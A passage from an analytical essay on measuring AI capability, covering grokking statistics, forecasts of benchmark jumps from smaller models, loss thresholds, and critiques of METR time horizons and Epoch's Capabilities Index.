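The researchers' main statistic is the index of dispersion. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Independent random events would give an index of 1, and a lower index means the counts are more regular. The index for correct words began near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words began low and ended near 1. The researchers treat this reversal as a sign of reorganisation inside the model.

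A simpler explanation for the reversal is that the share of correct words grows, which would produce it even if nothing else about the text changed. If a window holds 21 words and each is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the mean gives an index of 1 − q for correct words, and the same calculation gives q for incorrect ones. With 5 per cent of words correct, the two indices are 0.95 and 0.05. With 90 per cent correct, they are 0.10 and 0.90. The same arithmetic explains the general trend in another of their statistics, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for rare independent events. It doesn't explain why the index for correct words briefly returns towards 1 around epochs 230 to 250.

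The measures are therefore less independent than they seem. They also use an all-or-nothing rule, under which one wrong character makes a word incorrect. Steady improvement on single characters could produce a steeper rise in correct words, just as steady improvement on single digits produces a steeper rise in correct sums. The researchers also describe their text generation as greedy, meaning that the model always writes its most probable character, which adds another hard cut-off. Even the peak in incorrect words could arise simply because a model that has begun to write longer strings can make many more different mistakes than one that writes single letters.

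The paper acknowledges that it covers only one design and one small text, that other ways of generating text might move the transition, and that the link between the transition and changes inside the network is unresolved. A stronger test would compare the probabilities the network assigns to the correct characters across the same epochs.

### What a mechanism adds

A hidden measure that rises smoothly before the jump is easy to find if nothing else is required of it. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps to predict when the network will succeed, and they note that trivial ones exist. Someone who tries every code on a combination lock in order can measure progress smoothly by counting the codes tried, but the lock stays shut until they reach the right one. Such a measure has the same weakness as a function chosen to straighten a curve.

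The restricted loss has better support because Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from its outputs greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The measure therefore tracks the part of the network that produces the answers. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that account correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising.

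In the idealised parity network, the function that straightens the curve can be derived from the way the network learns, before anyone has seen the finished curve. Because v = 1/(1 − t), 1/v falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. It is 0.9 after a tenth of the training time and 0.8 after a fifth, so someone who could measure v could calculate when the network will succeed while the error rate is still 50.0 per cent. With four hidden positions instead of three, the equation changes and 1/v² falls in a straight line instead. The 2023 study of grokking had no equation of this kind, so the restricted loss could explain the delay but not predict when it would end.

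Knowing the mechanism a network uses gives a reason to prefer one metric for a particular question. At epoch 5,000, the restricted loss better measures how much of the addition mechanism has formed. Test accuracy, which is still low, is more useful to someone who needs the network to add unseen pairs correctly.

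## Forecasting jumps from smaller models

Prediction is a good way to tell a useful metric from one fitted in hindsight. Anyone who has seen a whole curve can find a function that straightens it, and no later result will prove that function wrong. But training and testing a larger model can show that a forecast made from small models was wrong.

### The surrogate-metric challenge

In 2023 Wei asked whether researchers could take the accuracy and cross-entropy loss of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into an exact-match score. He granted that a smoothly falling loss makes an eventual rise in exact match likely, but nobody had properly studied how accurately researchers could predict when the rise would come.

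Converting loss into accuracy is the harder half of the forecast. If every small model scores zero, the data don't show how accuracy depends on loss, so the forecaster needs a theory. The multiplication formula from the 2023 Stanford paper could serve as one. Suppose three models, each four times larger than the last, have losses of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 per token on answers of 20 tokens. All three would score practically zero. If the loss keeps halving at each step, the formula gives accuracies of 2, 14 and 37 per cent for the next three models. This forecast would fail if the loss stopped halving, or if a few tokens were much harder than the rest.

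Wei wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with about a thousandth of its training compute, but that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

### Comparing models at equal loss

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted task scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On each task, all three models followed the same curve. When they plotted the scores against compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

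On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and their scores on the same four tasks stayed close to what guessing would give.

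On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option had the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for uniform guessing among four options.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in the Stanford rescoring of LaMDA. They think the Stanford group divided each Brier score by the number of options, because the plotted values would otherwise be too low. Uniform guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. If they are right about the division, only the largest LaMDA model on one of the best-known smooth curves does better than guessing, while the smaller models improve smoothly but remain worse than guessing.

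These results are stronger evidence for a floor than for a sudden rise. Du and colleagues write that scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, though Berti and colleagues describe the same improvement as abrupt.

The threshold could also help with forecasting. The 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed it too, and took only about a twentieth of the processor time of the 32-billion model. A developer could train a small model for a long time, note the loss at which performance on a task starts to improve, and use scaling laws to estimate when a larger model will reach that loss. Du and colleagues suggest combining their results with scaling laws in this way, but they did not state a threshold in advance and then test it, and their 28 smaller models would not have revealed the threshold.

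### Is the threshold a product of the axis or the format?

Plotting scores against loss instead of model size changes the scale of the horizontal axis, which can alter how steep a rise looks. With the amount of training data fixed, Du and colleagues assume that the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. Suppose that L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3. Lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 then takes a model 1.8 times as large, while lowering it from 1.9 to 1.8 takes one ten times as large. A rise in scores between losses of 1.9 and 1.8 would therefore look steep against loss and gradual against the logarithm of size. A flat stretch before the rise would appear on either axis, because every model above a certain loss is also below a certain size.

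But loss carries information about a model's progress that compute lacks, so it is more than a re-expression of compute. Two of the models could have used equal compute and still have different scores, and no function of compute can put such points on one curve. On twelve tasks, the models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss.

That information is reliable only under fixed conditions. Losses depend on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing them directly across different training collections. Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, found a sharper failure when they continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version on the new language alone and another on a mix that included 20 per cent English. Both ended with almost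 the same loss on the new language, yet their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the other never made a similar gain. The version without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but the loss on Basque text did not reflect this.

Scores on MMLU might also stay flat because a model has learned some answers but can't yet handle the multiple-choice format, as with some of the partly reset Qwen models. But RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and the same models improved on it from the start. So the format alone is unlikely to explain the flat scores. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder, because RACE supplies an article that contains the answer.

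GSM8K is not multiple choice, and its scores rose above the floor at the same loss. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Du and colleagues marked GSM8K by exact match and did not rescore it with a continuous metric. The English test has 1,319 problems, so a model that solves one problem in 2,000 would score zero about half the time. Unlike the floor on MMLU, the floor on GSM8K may therefore come partly from the marking.

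### From log-probability to accuracy

Three authors of the 2023 critique returned to prediction a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation that leads from a model's raw probabilities to its score on a multiple-choice question:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, out of everything it could have written.
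2. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The model scores 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses all the shares instead.

The researchers ran this calculation for five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result at each step correlated with training compute, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 using the log-probability. After the division in step 3, only 40 per cent did. Accuracy lowered the correlations further, while the Brier score made little difference.

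Step 2 is a re-expression, so it did not change the rank correlations. Step 3 weakened them because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01. The correct option has a share of 40 per cent, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives 0.20 to the correct option, 0.25 to one wrong option and 0.05 to each of the others. The correct option is ten times as probable as before, but its share has fallen to 36 per cent and the model gets the question wrong.

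Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as compute grows, but for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A model that gives the correct option 40 per cent scores 1 if it spreads the other 60 evenly over three wrong options, but 0 if it puts all 60 on one of them. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this variation, so a forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes on each question. The researchers leave open whether anyone can extrapolate those changes.

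The 2023 paper treated smooth improvement and predictable improvement as a single finding that a continuous metric would reveal. The later paper separates the two. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous, does not restore the predictability lost in step 3, so the all-or-nothing rule in step 4 accounts for only part of the difficulty. The log-probability of the correct answer follows compute most closely, but it is not enough on its own to determine whether the model will choose that answer.

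Schaeffer and colleagues support this explanation with correlations, but they did not hold back any large models to test forecasts. The models they studied had at most 13 billion parameters. According to Du and colleagues, the largest Pythia model can't beat chance on MMLU, and when every model scores at chance, accuracy can't follow compute, whatever the reason for the floor. The explanation also covers only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't apply to the arithmetic jumps in GPT-3.

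### How far forecasts have reached

The most detailed recent success comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without a surrogate. Their formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants they fit separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. If α is 0.3 and a model solves half the problems, 6.7 times the compute should raise that to 68 per cent.

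The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. These are the errors for six of the twelve benchmarks and the average for all twelve:

| Benchmark | Task | Average error in percentage points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
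| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics in words | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| All twelve | | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The error on LBPP is small in points only because LBPP scores are low. A more flexible formula with a built-in bend had a slightly larger average error, at 2.5 points.

The formula has the same form as the one in the 2023 mirage paper, with compute in place of parameters. Plotting −ln(−ln Q) against the logarithm of compute should therefore give a straight line for every benchmark, with different slopes. One function that works on twelve benchmarks and on larger models is much better supported than a function fitted to one finished curve. Its success doesn't confirm that accuracy comes from multiplying token probabilities, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice.

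Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance because those scores were noisy. Their formula therefore predicts how a rise continues once it has begun, but not the initial rise above chance. A 6.7-fold gap in compute is also small compared with the 43-fold gap between the two largest Gopher models.

They report that their direct method extrapolated better than Wei's proposed two-stage method, in which errors in predicting the surrogate add to errors in converting it to the target metric. Chen and colleagues (2024) had some success with two stages. According to Berti and colleagues, they predicted loss from compute and then benchmark scores from loss, with relative errors of 5 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. But Krajewski and colleagues note that this conversion from loss to scores, too, was fitted to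 models whose scores had already risen above the floor.

Two methods come closer to forecasting the start of a rise. According to Berti and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem repeatedly until it succeeded. This reveals tiny success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero, and they used these rates to predict the scores of larger models. Their largest model had only 2.4 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used the size of this shift to estimate when larger models would acquire the ability without the extra training. Their method can forecast to at most four times the scale of the models they fitted. It is probably the nearest thing to an answer to Wei, though it changes the small models rather than finding a smoother metric.

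The success of such forecasts depends heavily on the conditions. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data on how task scores change with pre-training loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. This is compatible with the Apple results, because Krajewski and colleagues kept the model design fixed and, in their main test, the ratio of training tokens to parameters as well. A forecast can work well within one training recipe and fail when a developer changes it, as developers often do between generations of models.

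Berti and colleagues describe a similar weakness in work by Ye and colleagues (2023), who trained a small neural network to predict BIG-Bench scores. The network explained more than 95 per cent of the variation when the held-out results were chosen at random. The training data usually contains results similar to these, so the network only had to interpolate. Its predictions were worse for combinations of model family and task that it had never seen. Abilities with apparent jumps were harder to predict than others, but still partly predictable.

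Recent work hasn't settled whether jumps can be forecast from smaller models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge, and gives the old reason that small models all perform alike before an ability suddenly appears. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes on the easier problem of estimating the highest score that models with a given amount of compute can reach after further training, and examines how stable these ceilings are over time. A ceiling is useful for planning, but it doesn't predict the score of any particular model.

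### Finding no jump is not a forecast

Some studies report no jumps, which is different from showing that scores can be predicted. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested four CodeGen models, with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code and describing changes to code. They found no emergence, but they counted an ability as emergent only if the four models' scores were on average more than 0.10 away from a straight line fitted to them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

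The test could hardly have found any unpredictable jumps. In the researchers' example, the four exact-match scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1 per cent, and the result counts as predictable growth, although all four models almost always fail. Even scores of 0, 0, 0 and 80 per cent would count as predictable. The largest model is so far from the others on a linear size axis that the fitted line passes close to its score, and the average distance between the line and the scores is only 0.096. The researchers also fitted the line to all four scores, so they did not test whether the smaller three models predict the largest model's score.

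Sun and Wang's study is a more serious case. It found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But according to Berti and colleagues, further gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three benchmarks. Sun and Wang call this pattern gradual emergence. A forecaster who extended the early part of such a curve would get the later part wrong, even though the curve contains no jump.

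### Sharp but predictable

Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times, but above the threshold they learned them. The change also appeared in the validation loss, so all-or-nothing marking can't have produced it.

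Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. Rare facts get no capacity until the model is large enough or the facts are common enough. From this they derived that the minimum frequency at which a model of size M can learn a fact is proportional to M^−(α+1), where α describes how fast the loss on web text falls with size. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 20 times rarer. The relation also held for facts from Wikipedia across several families of public models.

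This is still a jump in the ordinary sense, but it no longer fits the 2022 definition of emergence, which required that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models. That requirement depends on the forecaster's knowledge as well as on the model. Someone who runs the smaller models on each problem a million times may be able to predict an ability that someone with a test of 200 problems cannot.

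Sharper jumps also require more precise forecasts of where they will come, because the same misplacement produces a larger error in the predicted score. Suppose a score rises from 5 to 80 per cent while compute doubles. A forecaster who misplaces the rise by a factor of two in compute can be wrong by 75 points. If the same rise takes ten doublings, the same mistake produces an average error of about 7.5 points.

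## Capability indices and time horizons

A jump on one test need not mean a jump in a model's overall ability, which researchers track by combining many tasks into a single number. The two best-known measures of this kind are METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has risen in nearly a straight line. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that charts of the two measures show much the same results on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

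### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's current suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks METR paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of their successful times, and for the rest it relies on estimates. Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to these results, which one can write as

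p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with an h of 12 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours if β is 1 and 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

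The horizon measures task length in human working time. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

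### The same results in minutes and in marks

Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model solves against the logarithm of its horizon and found a nearly straight line. The horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved. The same models' progress therefore looks roughly linear when measured in tasks solved and exponential when measured in minutes.

The figure of 6 points is about what one would expect from the make-up of the suite. No task takes longer than 30 hours, and the range from one second to 30 hours contains 16.7 doublings. If METR had spread its tasks evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add 100/16.7, or 6 points. If it had spread them evenly over the minutes instead, nearly all of them would take hours, and doubling the horizon would roughly double the score. The straight line in tasks solved therefore depends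 on how METR spaced the tasks. The horizon in minutes depends less on the spacing, because the minutes come from timing people and METR didn't choose them to give the curve a particular shape. Lewis accepts that the exponential relation is an empirical finding.

Estimates that METR (2026) released in January show how much the choice of axis matters when comparing models:

| Step | Horizon in minutes | Minutes gained | Doublings gained |
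|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 to 60 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 60 to 121 | 61 | 1.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 121 to 214 | 93 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 to 320 | 106 | 0.6 |

Each step is larger than the one before it in minutes but smaller in doublings, so which step is biggest depends on the unit. Neither column measures the speed of progress, because the steps took different lengths of time.

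Lewis uses a similar comparison to argue that minutes can't be proportional to capability. He puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. METR's March post confirms the figure for Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes. For Opus 4.5, METR had published 289 minutes on its first suite and 320 on its second. In March it issued a correction that cut recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Lewis's 293 would fit a cut of 8 per cent to the second estimate.

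The example depends on which tasks are included, though. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a few optimisation tasks that it had done unusually well on. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. If the same is true of Opus 4.5, the update added about two and a half hours to a horizon of nearly five.

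The argument applies beyond this pair of models, because anything that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in its whole earlier history. Anyone who takes the horizon as a direct measure of capability has to accept this about every recent seven-month period, and about the next one if the doubling continues.

### Is the exponential about people?

Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because they are measured by how long tasks take humans, and that time multiplies as tasks get harder. A child working out a times table may need many times as long as an adult who has memorised it, and the adult may need weeks for a maths problem that a doctoral student in the subject solves in an afternoon. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same factor, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon.

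The variation in people's completion times gives some support for this. Research on human tests generally finds that these times differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. METR found the same among the people it timed, and estimates that 80 per cent of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A two-hour task could therefore take one hour or four with different workers. If a faster group halved all the times, every horizon would halve too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

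One commenter on the essay replied that linear progress on a scale like Epoch's and exponential progress are the same thing in different units. For example, in the Bradley–Terry model of chess, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, plus a constant. A player who gains 400 Elo points becomes ten times as strong, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength.

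For chess, both units have a clear meaning, because being good at chess is close to being likely to win. Lewis objects that this doesn't carry over to general ability. A model that beats another in 99.9 per cent of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but nobody would conclude that it is 1,000 times better at programming. On LessWrong, another commenter recommended taking the logarithm of the horizon because the lines then become straight. Lewis answered that a convenient plot doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon, its logarithm or neither.

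### Epoch's index and its link function

Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Lewis gives its formula as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The link function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent, so the first is three units more capable than the second. Epoch fits all the Cs, Ds and αs to the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks.

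The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7 and now gives it 150. This change, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the relative sizes of gaps. But they do depend on the link function. Under the logistic function, going from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark requires one unit of capability, and so does going from 73 to 88. Under a straight line cut off at 0 and 100, the second step requires about two-thirds as much capability as the first.

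Epoch tested both, and according to Lewis its paper on the index found that the logistic function explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line 86.8 per cent, a difference too small to favour either. He doesn't think the choice matters much overall, because even a plain ranking of the models has a correlation of about 0.97 with the index. It matters more for judging small gaps, such as whether one minor update was larger than another.

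A more important assumption is that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape, although Epoch's formula lets them differ in difficulty and discrimination. Suppose instead that each benchmark b could have its own increasing curve, so that its score is f_b(C). One could then replace every capability C with g(C), for any strictly increasing function g, and replace every curve f_b with one that first undoes g, without changing the predicted scores. The data would determine the order of the models but not the sizes of the gaps between them, so the reparametrisation objection would apply to the whole index.

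If the benchmarks share a logistic shape, g can only move the zero and change the unit, so the gaps are meaningful. This assumption is empirical and could be false, because chess puzzles and science questions may not respond to general capability in the same way. Lewis doubts it partly because some of Epoch's plots look more S-shaped than others, but he also thinks the scores are too sparse and noisy to identify the true shapes.

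Even a perfect fit would put only the ability to answer benchmark questions on an interval scale. Epoch's researchers estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Lewis estimates that the later step is about 30 times as large when measured in minutes of time horizon.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

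Both measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the possible faster rate as one doubling every four months. Epoch's index shows a single change of pace around mid-2024.

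Lewis describes how Epoch checked the change against three other measures. It appeared in a subset of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark. An obvious possible cause is that developers began to release reasoning models, which use long chains of thought, at about that time.

A smooth transformation can't create a kink, so plotting horizons on a logarithmic axis can't explain the change. But a scale that joins two test suites can create one. Suppose ability grows by one unit a year, and a test gives 25 points to easy tasks spread evenly over five units of difficulty and 75 points to harder tasks spread evenly over the next five. The score rises by 5 points a year for five years and by 15 points a year for the next five, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

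Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite consists of very short tasks called Software Atomic Actions, and most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks. Lewis found that the share of tasks solved starts to rise faster near 25 per cent, where the suite shifts from the first set to the second. He thinks HCAST tasks have higher discrimination, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score.

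The benchmarks in Epoch's index changed from 2024 onwards, when developers and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without the part of Epoch's fitting method that pulls the values towards zero. The only mathematics benchmark from before 2024 has a discrimination 30 to 40 per cent below that of the others. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single test and so doesn't combine older and newer benchmarks. The index and the horizon may therefore agree because people started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models in both, in which case neither independently confirms the other.

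The difference in discrimination doesn't establish this explanation. Epoch's formula has a separate α for each benchmark so that a more discriminating test isn't mistaken for a more capable model. This correction works if the curves share a shape. Lewis grants that the same pattern would appear if the tests became more discriminating and the index measured the models correctly. He also mentions a simpler possibility, that older benchmarks look less discriminating because most of the models tested are recent and score near the top.

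Higher discrimination alone wouldn't make the total score on METR's suite rise faster. If many tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, a steeper curve for each task also means that fewer tasks are partly solved at any moment, and the two effects cancel out. The seam produces a kink only if the HCAST tasks are closer together in difficulty for models than their human times suggest.

Lewis expects long tasks to have higher discrimination because a long task resembles a chain of short ones, so small improvements on single steps multiply. How much steeper this makes the curve depends on the scale for ability. Raising the success rate on single steps from 99.31 to 99.74 per cent raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 50 to 77 per cent. The single-step improvement is only 0.43 percentage points, but it is about one unit in log-odds. A one-unit improvement would also raise success on a one-step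 task from 50 to 73 per cent, so on the log-odds scale the long task is barely more discriminating than the short one.

One of METR's results gives Lewis some further support. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Failures on easy tasks had made the original curve decline more slowly and so reach 50 per cent later. Lewis sees this as a sign that the short and long tasks need different slopes. METR's explanation is that models occasionally fail even trivial tasks, while a logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, so it can't itself have caused the change in the trend in 2024.

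Changes in the suite do affect the trend. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and that since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It didn't retest models from before 2023, so its longest trend line joins old results for those models to new results for later ones.

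The human times are another weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) reports a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the estimated times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if the estimates were double the true times, a model that mastered those tasks would seem to gain an extra doubling in time horizon.

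In the comments on Lewis's essay, one reader asked how he would test his explanation and proposed refitting the index using only benchmarks that are older than the models they score. Lewis expected the acceleration to weaken only slightly under this refit and to survive a change of link function. He wouldn't count either result as proof that the acceleration was real, but he would count its disappearance in either test as strong evidence against it, which makes his explanation hard to refute. He also suggested building a set of benchmarks with equal discrimination before and after 2024. This would test his explanation more directly because it would remove the feature he blames.

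### Claims that need only an order

Lizka Vaintrob argues in her essay on the y-axis problem that benchmark scores can loosely rank models and record when a model first passed a milestone. She argues that they can't show that progress is slowing, or that models are halfway to superhuman programming, because the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. On FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require.

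| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| One model solves more of a given test than another | The order of the scores |
| A model first solved half of a given test in March | The order and a date |
| One developer is eight months behind another on a test | The order and two dates |
| The trend in ability had a kink in 2024 | An axis that is smoothly related to ability |
| A release was a bigger leap than the last one | Units of equal size |
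| Progress is now twice as fast | Units of equal size |

Lags measured in months don't require a unit of capability. Neither does a claim about the doubling time of METR's horizon, as long as the claim is only about task lengths. Restating it as a claim that AI itself is improving exponentially does require a capability scale with equal units.

Some comparisons of leaps also hold on every increasing scale. The step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, for example, is larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 because the first contains the second. Lewis also allows that people can sometimes judge which of two gaps is larger without a unit of measurement. Most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, though nobody has a unit of democracy. He thinks capability is probably closer to a linear function of Epoch's index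 than of the index raised to the power 250, but not close enough to support precise claims about the speed of progress.

Re-expressing a metric doesn't change how models rank, but other changes to it can. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40 per cent of FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20 per cent of its hardest tier, and another that solves 60 and 5 per cent. The second leads by about 46 per cent to 35 if the four tiers count equally, but the first would lead by 25 to about 19 if the hardest tier made up three-quarters of the test. METR's altered data for Opus 4.6 show that fitting a curve can even give a better set of results a lower rank. Using one fixed slope for all models would prevent this, because each model's horizon would then depend only on its total score, weighted in METR's usual way. METR found that this version also predicted held-out results best.

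Vaintrob is less worried about METR's time horizons than about most scores, because they estimate a real quantity. Lewis objects that a real quantity can still be a distorted measure of capability. METR itself makes a similar distinction, reporting that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that a 50 per cent horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all tasks of that length.

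Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the task length that agents handle with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The Russian technology site iXBT gives some of OpenAI's figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Between March and the autumn, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points (23 against 22), but the longer ones improved more as a ratio (2.7 times against 2.0) and in log-odds (1.3 against 1.0). OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

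Recent claims about the speed of progress still use Epoch's index. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. By Mowshowitz's account, the public models alone could still fit an unchanged rate with one step up, and the steeper trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. That part of the dispute is about which models to count, so changing the scale would not resolve it. But the factor of two also assumes that a point on the index represents as much capability now as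 it did in 2024.

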